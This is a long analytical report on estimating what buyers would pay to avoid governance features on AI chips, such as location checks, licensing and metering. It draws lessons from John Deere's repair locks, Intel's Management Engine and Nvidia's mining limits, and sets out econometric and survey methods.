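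Ellis (2023), in *Where's The End to Rising Tractor Prices?*, estimated the premium from 14,878 auction sales between 2010 and 2022. Tractors with pre-Tier 4 engines sold for only 3.7% more than otherwise similar ones, or about $3,000 on an $80,000 tractor. The John Deere name added more than ten times as much, and the pandemic about twice as much. The poster gives no margin of error, and its data end before some of the highest prices. Still, the premium is far smaller than the auction stories suggest, and it reflects every change that came with the new engines. Many tractors in both groups already had dealer-only software, so we can't tell from this estimate how much of the premium is due to locks.

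Some owners remove the emissions equipment from newer machines, a practice US law has long prohibited. According to AgWeb's *$280,000? 18-Year-Old Semi Sells for Record Price*, sellers now advertise this openly because "it sells for more money". These machines still have controllers, so their higher price is better evidence that buyers dislike emissions equipment than that they dislike locks, although the removal may also involve changing the engine's software.

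The emissions standard may also have caused some adverse selection. It applies to new engines, so a farmer who objects to it can lawfully keep a dirtier old tractor running. The farmers who object most have the strongest reason to do so.

### A comparison that would isolate the locks

To measure what buyers pay to avoid a software lock, a researcher would need to compare two tractors that are otherwise nearly identical. The best pair would be the same model in similar condition, one built just before Deere made a common repair depend on its software and the other just after. Both would have to predate the Tier 4 emissions standards. Comparing a 1980 tractor with a 2020 one can't isolate the lock's effect on price, because the engine, cab, fuel use and remaining life also differ.

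Deere added controllers gradually over decades, so many models may have no clear dividing line. Researchers could instead study a change in access to repair. Suppose that after Deere releases its full software, tractors that need it rise in price by 14% while similar tractors that don't need it rise by 10%. The 4-percentage-point difference would be a reasonable estimate of what the lock had cost, provided nothing else affected the two groups differently.

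Colorado's farm equipment repair law, the first in any state, took effect in January 2024 and could have provided such a test, but buyers can cross state lines. A man from Washington state bought the 4455 in Kentucky, and someone from Tennessee bought the 4450 in Minnesota. If locked tractors became more valuable in Colorado, dealers could bring in more of them until the price difference shrank to the cost of transport.

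A change in emissions rules would also help show why buyers want older tractors. Machinery Pete reported in December 2025 that President Trump had talked about letting manufacturers build simpler, "pre-DEF style" tractors. If such tractors went on sale with dealer-only software and demand for old ones collapsed, software locks could not have been the main reason buyers wanted the old ones.

### The repair dispute from 2023 to 2026

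In 2023, Deere signed an agreement with the American Farm Bureau Federation promising farmers better access to repair, but it kept the full version of Service ADVISOR for dealers. When the FTC sued, John Deere (2025) called itself "an industry leader in self-repair resources" and listed its manuals, videos, online parts shop and customer software. The complaint quotes a Deere employee who thought the customer version would be too expensive for nearly everyone, "but then we can't be accused of not making it available".

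Farmers also brought a class action in 2022, which Deere agreed in April 2026 to settle by paying $99 million and providing digital repair tools for ten years. A federal judge gave preliminary approval on 18 May, according to Paul, Weiss' *FTC Settles Right to Repair Monopolization Case Against Deere*. Levine (2026) explains in *John Deere $99M Right-to-Repair Settlement* that farmers who have paid dealers for repairs to large equipment since January 2018 can claim until 31 December 2026.

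The class action gives a rough idea of what the locks cost farmers. *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a report that the payment covers between 26% and 53% of the alleged overcharges, which implies a total of about $190 million to $380 million. The FTC counted at least 1.8 million Deere farm machines in the United States. Even if only a tenth of them were large enough to matter, the overcharge would be about $1,000 to $2,100 per machine over eight years. That alone wouldn't justify paying tens of thousands of dollars more for an old tractor. But the figure leaves out crops lost while a farmer waits for a technician, and avoiding that risk could be worth much more than the repair bill.

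The FTC and five states announced their own settlement with Deere on 8 July. The FTC says that for ten years Deere must give farmers and independent repairers the same capabilities as dealers, on fair and reasonable terms. These include clearing fault codes, pairing new parts and restarting a machine after an emissions shutdown. Deere must also share future tools once more than half of its US dealers have them. The order needed a judge's signature to take effect.

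Deere already sells a newer tool, Pro Service, which connects to a machine by cable or Wi-Fi and helps diagnose faults. Tsai quotes a September 2026 Wired report that the tool had about 1,000 daily users after a year. Few tractors break down on any given day, so the total number of farmers who have used it may be much higher, but Wired found that some customers didn't know it existed.

### Whether old tractors lost value when repair became easier

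If farmers had been paying a lot to avoid locks, old tractors should have become cheaper relative to new ones as access improved. The available prices don't show this. AgWeb's *Used Equipment Auction Prices Shatter Records as Market Surges* reports that prices for good used equipment were still rising in 2026, and Peterson expected them to keep rising into 2027. He attributed the increase to a shortage of used machines after two years of weak sales of new ones.

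Farm Equipment's *Row-Crop Tractor Values Strengthen but Unevenly* found in 2026 that late-model tractors with few hours had gained value while heavily used ones recovered more slowly. Better access to repair would produce roughly this pattern, but so would scarcity. It is also too early to expect much effect from the July settlement, because buyers need time to learn whether the new tools work.

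### What tractor prices can and cannot show about chips

Comparing the prices of old and new AI chips to measure buyers' aversion to governance features would run into the same problem as with tractors. Nvidia's signed attestation works on Blackwell chips and not on the older H100, but Blackwell chips are also faster and have more memory. A better test would compare rents for the same chip from two providers in the same country, only one of which uses Fleet Intelligence.

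The dispute also shows that customers can resent a feature strongly without leaving. The FTC says Deere sold more large tractors in the United States than its two biggest rivals combined in every financial year from 2012 to 2021. Replacing a machine can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so many farmers kept their Deeres and lobbied or sued instead. If Nvidia required location checks, it could likewise keep nearly all its customers and still face years of pressure to drop the checks.

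Farmers can use old hardware to avoid manufacturer controls for much longer than AI developers can. A tractor that lasts 14,000 hours works for 37 years at about 380 hours a year, the average in Daninger and Gunderson's data. Folland's 2019 corn crop, grown with 40-year-old equipment, beat the Minnesota average. The A100, by contrast, fell far behind newer AI chips in about five years, so a stockpile of chips without governance features would not serve a developer of the most capable models for long.

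## Intel's Management Engine and the customers who wanted it disabled

Since about 2008, Intel has built a second, hidden computer called the Management Engine into most of its chipsets, the chips that connect a processor to the rest of the machine. Buyers of new Intel computers have had no option to get one without it. Some of Intel's most security-conscious customers wanted it removed, but they managed only to limit it, and most of them kept buying from Intel.

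### A second computer inside the first

The Management Engine is a small processor with its own operating system. *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode*, by the Moscow security company Positive Technologies, explains that the engine can reach nearly all the data on the computer because it sits in a chip that carries almost all the traffic between the main processor and other devices. Windows and Linux can't monitor the engine, and it can keep working when the computer is switched off but still plugged in. It runs only code that Intel has signed, and Intel keeps that code secret.

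The Management Engine has some essential functions, including starting the main processor and managing its power. On many business computers it also runs Active Management Technology (AMT), which lets a company's IT staff control a machine remotely and reinstall its operating system. Intel sells AMT with other business features under the name vPro. Processors from Intel's main rival, AMD, contain an equivalent called the Platform Security Processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel AMT Vulnerability Shows Intel’s Management Engine Can Be Dangerous*.

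The Management Engine exists to run and protect the machine, not to help an outsider check or limit its use, so it isn't a governance feature. But like the Management Engine, the firmware for an offline licence would be code that the owner can't replace and that has authority over the whole device.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, set out the main objections in May 2017. Owners could not inspect the engine's code or opt out of running it. One of its modules could track a stolen laptop and wipe it remotely. EFF accepted that some people might find this useful but thought the owner should decide whether to have it. It asked Intel for documentation, a way to audit the code, and either a supported way to disable the engine or a minimal version that the public could check. It doubted that Intel processors would be suitable for many kinds of critical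 infrastructure without these changes.

### The flaws disclosed in 2017

EFF was responding to a flaw in AMT that Intel (2017) had disclosed on 1 May and rated critical, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10. The flaw let an attacker bypass the password check and take over the remote-management functions. The attacker could then watch the screen, type commands or install a different operating system.

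Far fewer machines were exposed than one might assume from the severity score. The attack worked over a network only if someone had switched on AMT and set it up, and ordinary consumer PCs were unaffected. Ronald Minnich, a Google engineer, estimated that around a billion systems had the bug, but he seems to have counted seven years of sales, including machines that attackers couldn't reach. Attackers did use the flaw, though. NIST, the US standards agency, records that the government added it to its catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities in January 2022, nearly five years after the disclosure.

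On 20 November 2017, Intel (2017) disclosed a second group of flaws, in the engine itself and in related systems for servers and small devices. The flaws could let an attacker run code without the user or the operating system seeing it. Nearly all required access to the machine itself, and the one exploitable over a network required administrator privileges.

The November flaws could also let an attacker impersonate the engine, so nobody could trust a computer's reports about its own security. A similar flaw in an AI chip's governance feature would make the buyer's machine less secure, and the regulator could receive a convincing report from a chip that someone had tampered with.

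### A setting made for a US government programme

In August 2017, three researchers at Positive Technologies found an undocumented setting that stops most of the engine's functions soon after the computer starts. A label in Intel's files linked the setting to the High Assurance Platform, a security framework developed by the US National Security Agency. Intel confirmed the link in a statement that appeared in The Register's *Intel ME controller chip has secret kill switch* (2017). Intel said computer makers had requested the setting to support a customer's evaluation of the framework. Intel had done only limited testing of the setting and did not officially support it.

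This is good evidence that at least one customer with high security needs wanted less of the engine than Intel normally supplied. It doesn't show how much such customers would have paid. Intel mentioned an evaluation but no purchases in its statement, and neither Intel nor the NSA has published how many government computers use the setting.

Even these customers didn't get the engine removed. The parts of it that start the computer still run, so any flaws in them remain. In *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode*, a message to a firmware developers' mailing list, Pearson (2017) wrote that it was "rather far from the truth" to call either Intel's engine or AMD's equivalent disabled. According to *Hardware vendors offering systems with Intel ME disabled*, another message on that list, Intel has never offered anyone hardware without the engine.

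Intel had put the setting in chips it also sold to the public. Within months of its discovery, small computer makers were selling laptops with the engine disabled. A chipmaker that let a trusted defence ministry switch off a licence check could run into the same problem, because a smuggler who found a hidden but unprotected setting could use it too. To prevent this, the chipmaker would have to require a signed authorisation for each exempt chip, which would mean more paperwork for the ministry and another key to guard.

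### Google's attempt to shrink the engine

Google had engineers who could work on the problem. At a conference in Prague in October 2017, Minnich described a project to shrink the hidden firmware on servers, with help from companies including Cisco and the investment firm Two Sigma. LWN's *Replacing x86 firmware with Linux and Go* reports that the team would have preferred to remove the engine entirely, but a computer without it might not start, or might shut down after 30 minutes. On one small board, the team cut the engine's software from 5 MB to 300 KB. The project also removed the engine's web server and networking software.

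The wider project also replaced other firmware and cut one server's start-up time from eight minutes to 20 seconds. A company with no security concerns could still want the faster start-up, although Minnich called it "maybe the single least important part" of the work.

Minnich didn't think switching to AMD was a real solution, because its processors also contained closed code. Google could have moved to a quite different type of processor, but that would have meant adapting software across its data centres. Paying a few engineers to shrink the engine was probably much cheaper. Their work shows that Google disliked the engine enough to spend some money on shrinking it, but one project can't show how much more it would have spent.

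### Computers sold with the engine disabled

Other customers could buy a computer with the engine already disabled. Purism, a small American company, announced in October 2017 that its laptops now came this way, and it offered owners of recent models a software update to disable the engine (Purism, 2017). The laptops started at $1,399 or $1,599, depending on the model, according to *Purism Is Offering Laptops with Intel's Management Engine Disabled*. They also had physical switches that cut off the camera, microphone and wireless connections, so the prices don't show how much customers paid to have the engine disabled.

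System76, which sells Linux computers, announced the next month that it would disable the engine on laptops with Intel's sixth-, seventh- and eighth-generation processors. It left the engine on in its desktops, according to Neowin's *Linux hardware vendor outlines Intel Management Engine firmware plan*. System76 also implored Intel to let the engine remain possible to disable (Nistor, 2017, *System76 to disable Intel Management Engine on its notebooks*). Its business depended on an option that Intel didn't officially support and could remove.

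Dell's involvement is stronger evidence of demand, because Dell is one of the world's largest PC makers and did not rely on a reputation for privacy to sell computers. In December 2017, shoppers noticed that Dell offered an option to make the engine inoperable on some of its business laptops. Dell told PC Perspective (2017) that it had provided this service "for a number of years" because some commercial customers had asked for it. Those customers must have objected to the engine before the flaws of 2017 became public. Dell said it had put the option on its website by mistake and meant it for a select number of customers, who should order it through a sales representative.

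### What Dell's charge of about $21 measures

Computer makers rarely put a price on removing a subsystem, but Dell had several prices for disabling Intel's Management Engine. Liliputing, a technology site, found charges of $17 to $30 on three models in the United States. Slashdot's *Dell Begins Offering Laptops With Intel's 'Management Engine' Disabled* gave a range of $20.92 to $40. *Dell now offers PCs with Intel Management Engine disabled* (Tyson, 2017) reported that the option was free on one rugged laptop on Dell's British site.

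Dell may later have stopped charging to disable the Management Engine and started charging for the advanced management features instead. A Liliputing reader reported that the Latitude 14 Rugged now came with the engine disabled at no cost, while the advanced management features cost $20.92 extra. Another reader reported paying nothing to have the engine disabled on a Dell workstation ordered in December 2019. These are customers' comments rather than a Dell price list, but they suggest that the $20.92 charge partly reflected how Dell packaged its options.

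Even if Dell charged a fixed $20.92 to disable the engine, you couldn't tell from its sales the most a buyer would pay. Suppose a law firm would pay up to $80 a laptop and a defence ministry up to $5,000. Both would pay Dell $20.92, so its receipts would look the same. If each buyer also loses remote-management functions worth $50 a laptop, avoiding the engine costs $70.92 in total. A well-informed buyer who chooses the option must therefore value avoiding the engine at $70.92 or more.

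The buyers who didn't choose the option reveal even less. Some may have valued it at under $20.92, but most had probably never heard of it. A Liliputing reader who called Dell's business sales line found that the staff hadn't heard of it either. To estimate how aversion varies among buyers, a researcher would need to know how many informed customers took the option at each of several prices, and Dell has never published such figures.

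The reversed charge is even harder to interpret. If the version with remote management costs $20.92 more, a company that doesn't need remote management will choose the disabled version to save money. Its choice would look like an objection to the engine even if the company had none.

### China's call for a review of Intel

On 16 October 2024 the Cybersecurity Association of China, an industry group with close ties to the state, called for a security review of Intel products, according to CNN (2024). Geopolitechs reports that the association claimed Intel's Management Engine was a backdoor and suspected Intel of having collaborated with the NSA. Intel denies that the engine is a backdoor. But it had built a way to limit the engine for customers evaluating an NSA programme and had not told other customers, so foreign buyers had some reason to be suspicious.

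Besides the Management Engine, the association complained about unreliable processors, Intel's conduct over Xinjiang and the way Intel's financial reports listed Taiwan. China's internet regulator had previously used cybersecurity reviews to put political pressure on the ride-hailing company Didi and the American memory maker Micron, according to Trivium China's *Cybersecurity Association of China calls for cybersecurity review into Intel* (2024). Chinese chipmakers stood to gain, and shares in Loongson, which makes processors that compete with Intel's, rose 9.1% after the announcement, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Chip Stocks Jump as Intel Comes Under Fire for Security Weaknesses*.

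Security concerns and industrial policy are hard to separate here, as in the later dispute over Nvidia's H20. Ordinary Chinese buyers had shown little sign of avoiding Intel. CyberInsider reports that in 2022, five years after the flaws became public, Intel still had 75% of the Chinese market for desktop processors and 91% of the Chinese market for x86 servers, the most common type of server.

### The engine in 2026

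Intel has kept the engine, which it now calls the Converged Security and Management Engine, and has made its firmware harder to alter. Since version 12, the chip permanently records the minimum security version it will accept, so nobody can reinstall an older version with known flaws, according to TechPowerUp. This protects owners from attackers but also gives them less control over their machines. Petrie's design for offline licensing depends on the same protection.

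Buyers can still find computers with a limited engine. System76 says in *What is the Intel Management Engine?* that it disables the engine on laptops when doing so doesn't break anything. Fudzilla reported that System76 was still doing this with Intel's 13th-generation processors, although a hardware problem prevented it on some 11th-generation models. Dell lists a recent rugged laptop as "Intel vPro Disabled", but that turns off the remote-management features and leaves the rest of the engine running.

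Other customers want more remote management. Dell advertises a service that activates AMT over the internet the first time an employee starts a new laptop, so that nobody in the IT department has to handle it. Intel also once sold Anti-Theft Technology, which let a company remotely disable a stolen laptop. Tom's Hardware found that the feature was inactive until the owner subscribed to a service. Intel discontinued the service in 2015, so it may not have been very popular. Still, its customers paid for a kind of control that foreign governments fear in AI chips, and could accept it because they decided when to use it.

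### Why most customers stayed with Intel

Intel's sales didn't visibly suffer from the 2017 disclosures. Its annual revenue rose from $62.8 billion that year to $77.9 billion in 2020. Revenue fell sharply after 2021, partly because demand for PCs slumped and some customers switched to AMD. But AMD's chips also contain this kind of subsystem, so those customers didn't avoid it by switching.

Intel's total revenue is too large to show whether a few customers who strongly objected to the Management Engine left. If buyers of 100,000 computers had rejected Intel processors costing $200 each, Intel would have lost $20 million, or 0.03% of its 2017 revenue. Many of the customers who kept buying Intel processors had no good alternative, and many didn't know the engine existed, so their purchases don't show that they would have been happy with it if they had understood it and had an easy way to avoid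 it.

The customers known to have wanted the engine limited included participants in a government security programme, a large technology company and people who cared a lot about privacy. Nothing suggests they had broken any rule, and the engine wasn't designed to catch rule-breakers. The most careful lawful buyers of AI chips may likewise be the first to ask a chipmaker to remove a governance feature.

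Most of these customers could also get some of what they wanted without leaving Intel. Large buyers of AI chips might likewise negotiate an exemption with Nvidia and stay on its hardware. If the regulator kept a register of chips exempt from reporting, it could at least distinguish between a ministry's exempt chip and a smuggled one that had stopped reporting.

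## Estimating what buyers would pay to avoid a feature

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of what buyers would pay to avoid a governance feature on an AI chip. Official figures cover only the cost of running a scheme. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the Act would cost BIS $12 million through 2031, for ten extra staff, and that companies would spend less than $214 million a year giving the Commerce Department information. The company figure excludes the cost of the security mechanisms themselves, because export licence conditions don't legally count as a mandate on business. The document does not estimate lost sales.

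Researchers haven't estimated what buyers would pay to avoid governance features. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares mechanisms by feasibility but explicitly leaves out their economic costs and who would support or oppose them. An amendment that went to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have the Commerce Department analyse the cost of implementing such mechanisms, but buyers might pay far more or far less than that cost to avoid them.

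An analyst would therefore have to make an estimate. Market prices are a sensible place to start because they show what buyers actually paid. Surveys can cover features that nobody sells yet.

### Comparing the prices of governed and ungoverned chips

The usual way to put a price on one feature of a product is a hedonic regression, which relates the price to all the product's features at once. For AI chips, it could take this form:

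ln *P* = *a* + *bG* + *c*₁ ln(speed) + *c*₂ ln(memory) + *c*₃(age) + *c*₄(warranty) + *c*₅(place of sale) + error

Here *P* is the price, and *G* is 1 for a governed chip and 0 for an ungoverned one. Researchers at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics tried a similar method on cloud services in 2023, according to *The Price of Intelligence* (2026).

If *b* is −0.05, governed chips sell for about 4.9% less than otherwise similar ungoverned ones. *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a study of running AI models on discarded GPUs, cites a British retailer's quote of $600,000 for a system with eight B200s, or $75,000 per GPU. At that price the discount would be about $3,700 a chip.

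The analyst needs a few hundred sales, ideally of the same chip model with and without the feature, so that the feature's effect on price can be separated from that of other changes. This was a problem with tractors whose locks came with new engines. The prices should also be what buyers paid, not list prices. *The Price of Intelligence* describes a 2018 study of microprocessors in which the posted prices of older chips stopped changing, so an index based on them understated how fast prices were falling.

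Even with perfect data, *b* depends on how scarce ungoverned chips are as well as on buyers' preferences, so it doesn't measure the average buyer's aversion. Suppose 1,000 buyers want one chip each and 1,000 chips are for sale. 200 of the buyers would pay $10,000 to avoid the feature, and the other 800 don't care. If 300 of the chips are ungoverned, the 200 averse buyers can all have one, and the other 100 go to people who won't pay extra. Both kinds of chip then sell for the same price, and *b* is zero. If only 100 chips are ungoverned, the averse buyers bid against each other and the gap approaches $10,000. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out that chipmakers are still producing chips without these mechanisms in growing numbers. The gap could therefore be small at first, even if some buyers object strongly.

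Legal risk also distorts *b* if authorised dealers sell the governed chips and smugglers sell some of the ungoverned ones, because smugglers charge extra for the risk. Controlling for the country of sale doesn't remove this distortion, because both kinds of seller may operate in the same country. The analyst would have to compare only lawful sales by similar sellers, which leaves out most evaders.

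### Graphics cards that Nvidia slowed for mining

The closest thing to a clean comparison comes from gaming graphics cards. In 2021, when people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying them up, Nvidia began selling versions that mined it at half the normal rate, according to AnandTech's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*. For several models, buyers could choose between a limited card and an older, nearly identical card without the limit.

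In November 2021, Nvidia cards without the mining limit sold on eBay for about 10–20% more than limited ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *eBay Historical GPU Prices 2023* (2023), which attributes the gap to miners. The average RTX 3070 sold for $1,193, so the premium was roughly $120 to $240. Gamers who didn't mine had no reason to pay it, so the gap reflects only miners' aversion to the limit. It was visible only because there were enough miners to bid up the price.

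Pirzada reported in *Rare NVIDIA Non-LHR RTX 3080 Cards* that the increase largely followed how much each card could earn from mining. Tom's Hardware found that by January 2022 an unlimited RTX 3070 earned less than $2 a day. The limiter then reduced a miner's income by at most $1 a day before electricity costs, so someone who had paid $240 extra for an unlimited card would have needed at least eight months to recover it. Mining was legal, so miners didn't risk prosecution by buying the limited card. An export evader has more to lose, so the percentages don't carry over to AI chips. But a similar calculation, based on the income a feature would block, can put an upper limit on what an evader would pay to avoid it.

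### A choice experiment

In a choice experiment, buyers choose repeatedly between offers that differ in price and features. The analyst then calculates which trade-offs best explain their choices. The standard model gives every offer a score called utility. Suppose the choices fit this equation, where metering is 1 if the chip has it and 0 if it doesn't:

*utility* = −0.05 × (price in thousands of dollars) − 0.6 × (metering) + other features

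Metering lowers utility by 0.6 and each extra $1,000 lowers it by 0.05, so metering is as unwelcome as a price increase of

0.6 ÷ 0.05 = 12 thousand dollars

The aversion to metering is therefore $12,000 a chip. The model also predicts the share of buyers who would choose each offer. If an unmetered chip's utility is higher than a metered chip's by *d*, the share choosing the unmetered chip is 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᵈ). At equal prices, *d* is 0.6 and 65% choose the unmetered chip. If the metered chip is $12,000 cheaper, *d* is zero and buyers split evenly.

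The result is a ratio of two uncertain numbers, so it can be much less precise than it looks. If the standard errors are 0.15 for metering and 0.01 for price, and the two errors are independent, the 95% range runs from about $4,500 to $19,500. The average can also hide large differences between buyers. Every buyer might be willing to pay $12,000, or one in ten might be willing to pay $120,000 and the rest nothing. More complex models estimate this spread by letting the weight on metering differ between buyers, and any study of which buyers leave would need such a model.

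A survey for AI chips could use the attributes below. The last two columns show one of the choices a respondent might face.

| Attribute | Possible values | Offer A | Offer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per chip | $34,000, $40,000, $46,000 or $58,000 | $40,000 | $46,000 |
| Location verification | None, or a daily timing check accurate to about 20 miles | Daily check | None |
| Offline licensing | None, yearly renewal or renewal every 90 days | None | Yearly renewal |
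| Workload metering | None, total operations only or detailed records | Total operations only | None |
| Who runs the features and receives the data | Nvidia, an auditor in the buyer's country or the US government | Nvidia | US government |
| Delivery | One month or six months | Six months | One month |

The three features have to vary independently across offers. If metering always came with licensing, no amount of data could show which one buyers disliked. The analyst should also estimate the effect of the recipient separately for each feature, since a defence ministry might let its own country's auditor hold usage records but refuse any outside control over licences. Offers with none of the three features would leave the recipient blank.

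Each respondent could see ten pairs and would always have the option of choosing neither, because some buyers would rather rent. Two hundred respondents would then provide 2,000 choices. The widest price gap in the table is $24,000, so if a ministry picked the ungoverned chip every time, the survey could show only that it would probably pay more than $24,000 to avoid the feature. Some pairs should make the governed chip more expensive, because some buyers may pay extra for the feature. Ammann and Dalrymple argue in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification* that AI developers want verification so that they can make credible claims about their models.

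The analyst should survey people who approve chip purchases and weight their answers by the number of chips their organizations buy. Otherwise a hundred universities would outweigh a neocloud that buys more chips than all of them combined. There are too few frontier developers for a statistical survey, so the analyst would have to interview them.

The main weakness is that respondents don't have to pay for what they choose. A neocloud has reason to exaggerate its aversion to the feature if it opposes the Chip Security Act, or to understate it if it hopes for export approval. One remedy is to tell respondents that a chipmaker will honour one of their choices, picked at random, as a real offer.

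### What people and companies say about privacy and sovereignty

The design above borrows from *Do People Around the World Care Where Their Data Are Stored?* (Prince and Wallsten, 2023), which reports choice experiments in seven countries. Respondents chose between hypothetical services, such as banks and smartphones, that differed in how much they would pay the respondent, up to $4.25 a month, and in how they shared different kinds of personal data. A service might keep the data private, share it only with companies at home, or also share it abroad. Prince and Wallsten measured how much more people wanted to be paid to let their data leave the country.

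That premium was statistically different from zero in only 22 of 175 combinations of country, service and data type. Chance alone would produce about nine if the threshold was the conventional 5%. Keeping the data out of China and Russia made no detectable difference in five of the countries, and people in Japan and South Korea preferred not to exclude them. Respondents generally valued keeping some data private, especially bank balances and facial images, but they cared much less about which country received the data than about whether anyone received it. A bank's customers might feel the same way, but a defence ministry is very unlikely to.

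Surveys that don't ask respondents to make trade-offs give a very different impression. *Cloud Report 2026* (2026), from the German digital industry association Bitkom, found that 98% of companies using or considering cloud services cared about the provider's country of origin. In Bitkom's *Deutsche Cloud* (2026), 85% thought Germany was too dependent on American cloud companies, up from 78% a year earlier, but only four in ten would accept any drawbacks to use a German cloud. A summary of the same survey by the German hosting company firstcolo, *Cloud Report 2026* (2026), notes that American providers still dominate the market.

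Individual users' answers are inconsistent too. In heise's *Data protection trumps price*, 65% of cloud users put European servers and data protection ahead of a low price, even if European providers cost more, but only 39% would use European services exclusively if prices were competitive. The word "exclusively" may explain part of the gap, but people who really ranked location above price should readily choose European services at competitive prices.

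Sponsors can also affect the answers. BSA, a software industry group that argues for open markets, commissioned a YouGov survey of more than 5,300 people in five European countries (BSA 2026). Respondents valued quality, price and security more than the location of a company's headquarters. Bitkom asked companies directly about origin, while BSA's survey compared it with other things people want. Both groups represent businesses with a stake in the result. Neither survey measured how much respondents would pay for independence.

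### What customers pay for a sovereign cloud

Amazon Web Services (AWS) charges extra for its European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in Germany in January 2026 and which EU-based staff run separately from AWS's other data centres. tecRacer's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud (ESC)* (2026) compared six services and found that each cost about 15% more than in AWS's ordinary Frankfurt region. AWS put the premium at 10–15%, according to Futurum Group's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud Debuts with Independent EU Infrastructure*, which adds that customers pay a similar premium for AWS's US government-compliant cloud.

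But european.cloud compared three services and found the sovereign cloud slightly cheaper than Frankfurt, probably because it compared euro prices with dollar prices without converting them. In tecRacer's example, a terabyte of storage costs €247.58 in the sovereign cloud and $250.88 in Frankfurt. The euro figure is 1% smaller, but it converts to $287.98, which is 15% more than the Frankfurt price, so an analyst who overlooks the exchange rate can miss the premium entirely.

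A 15% premium on a $40,000 chip would be $6,000. As with Dell's charge for disabling the Management Engine, the premium is only the minimum that informed customers who pay it would be willing to pay. They might have paid far more, particularly since the sovereign cloud launched without several services or any GPUs. Some customers may also pay because a regulator requires it. AWS hasn't published how many Frankfurt customers moved, which would show how common such a strong preference is.

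### Learning from voluntary uptake

If a feature is optional, a chipmaker can offer similar customers different discounts for accepting it and see how many accept at each level. Suppose 20% accept a location check with no discount, 45% accept it for $500 off each chip, and 80% accept it for $2,000 off. Then 20% have an aversion of zero or less, 25% are between zero and $500, 35% are between $500 and $2,000, and the last 20% would need more than $2,000. The chipmaker can therefore estimate how aversion varies across customers from their real decisions. Nvidia could have run such a trial while Fleet Intelligence was still optional everywhere.

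The closest existing estimate comes from car insurance. *Buying Data from Consumers* (Jin and Vasserman, 2019) studied an American insurer that gave new customers a discount if they plugged in a device that recorded their driving for up to six months. The data covered more than a million drivers and 50 million price quotes. The discounts varied, and the programme reached different places at different times, so Jin and Vasserman could separate drivers' dislike of monitoring from the financial incentives.

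NBER's *Voluntary Self-Monitoring in the Auto Insurance Market* (2021) estimates that the average driver would pay $93 to avoid being monitored. This is roughly 12% of the premium, since the paper equates $13.30 with 1.7% of the premium, which implies a premium of about $780. The paper notes that the $93 may include the effort of driving more carefully as well as concern for privacy.

Safer drivers disliked monitoring less, so selection was stronger than the discounts alone would have produced. Drivers became 30% safer while the monitoring device was in the car. This accounts for only 64% of the difference in risk between monitored and unmonitored drivers, and much of the rest probably comes from safer drivers choosing to take part. This is direct evidence that a voluntary check attracts people who need it less, though nobody has shown this for chips.

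Drivers also passed up an average of $284 a year by not switching to a cheaper insurer. An analyst who ignored this inertia could wrongly conclude that drivers who didn't sign up for monitoring strongly objected to it, or that those who stayed with their insurer were satisfied. A related problem is that people may learn how much a feature bothers them only after trying it, so Soleymanian, Weinberg and Zhu (2021) modelled when drivers dropped out as well as when they joined.

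Uptake alone doesn't show why people refuse. The economist Lin distinguishes an intrinsic dislike of being watched from an instrumental wish to hide information that would cost money if revealed. A chip survey could separate these motives by offering the same location check in two versions, one that reports to investigators and one whose data nobody may use for enforcement. A bank concerned about confidentiality would dislike both, while a smuggler who trusted the restriction on the second would mind only the first.

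### Reading aversion from tenders

Public tenders sometimes show how much more officials would pay to avoid foreign control. Suppose a ministry deducts one point from a bid for each 1% of extra cost and awards ten points for freedom from foreign control. It would then pay up to 10% more for that freedom, or an extra $4,000 on a $40,000 chip.

Many tenders make control a condition of entry instead. In October 2025, the European Commission invited bids for €180 million of cloud services that had to meet strict sovereignty criteria (Chmura, 2025, *From Vision to Practice*). The €180 million is the value of the whole contract, so estimating the premium for sovereignty would also require prices from the providers that the criteria ruled out, which may never have bid. Officials may also write such conditions to support European companies, in which case the extra cost partly pays for industrial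 policy.

### Comparing rents before and after Nvidia's requirement

IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that Nvidia's new rule covers neoclouds outside the United States but not American ones, which allows a natural comparison between the two groups. Comparing them at a single moment would be misleading, because GPU rental prices vary widely between providers. IntuitionLabs (2026) found in September that large cloud companies charged about $6.88 to $14.24 an hour for a GPU, compared with $1.99 to $6.79 at neoclouds and marketplaces. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis attributes the higher prices to the large clouds' corporate customers.

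It is better to compare changes, as in the earlier example of tractor prices:

*effect* = (change in rent at foreign neoclouds) − (change in rent at American neoclouds)

Suppose rents for the same chip start at $5.00 an hour in both places, then fall to $4.80 in Europe and $4.92 in the United States. The effect is −$0.20 − (−$0.08) = −$0.12 an hour, or about $3,150 a chip over three years of continuous use. Subtracting the American change removes the effect of anything that moved both markets, such as the shortage that raised H100 rents by 40% in early 2026, described in SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

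However, the US rule on renting to Chinese companies took effect 11 days before Nvidia's announcement, and rents in Asia were already falling, so Europe is a better place to measure the effect than Malaysia. Tenants who leave European providers may move to American ones and push up rents there, which would exaggerate the effect. The result also measures only the tenants' aversion, and the neocloud may have its own objections.

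Price data are another problem. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes an hourly index that blends prices from large clouds, neoclouds and marketplaces. The index is useful for following the whole market but hides price differences between providers. *Robustness Evaluation of GPU Cloud Pricing Benchmarks under Incomplete Observations* (2026) analyses 756,152 records from the rental marketplace Vast.ai, from October 2022 to November 2026, and finds no source for the true prices of offers that don't appear. If neoclouds that refuse Fleet Intelligence lose their supply of chips and stop advertising, their prices will disappear from the data just when an analyst needs them.

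### Setting limits on what evaders would pay

A smuggler won't fill in a survey, and would have no reason to answer honestly. An analyst can still set a ceiling, because an evader won't pay more to avoid a feature than the feature would cost it:

*aversion* ≤ the smallest of: added expected loss, expected profit from the scheme, cost of defeating the feature

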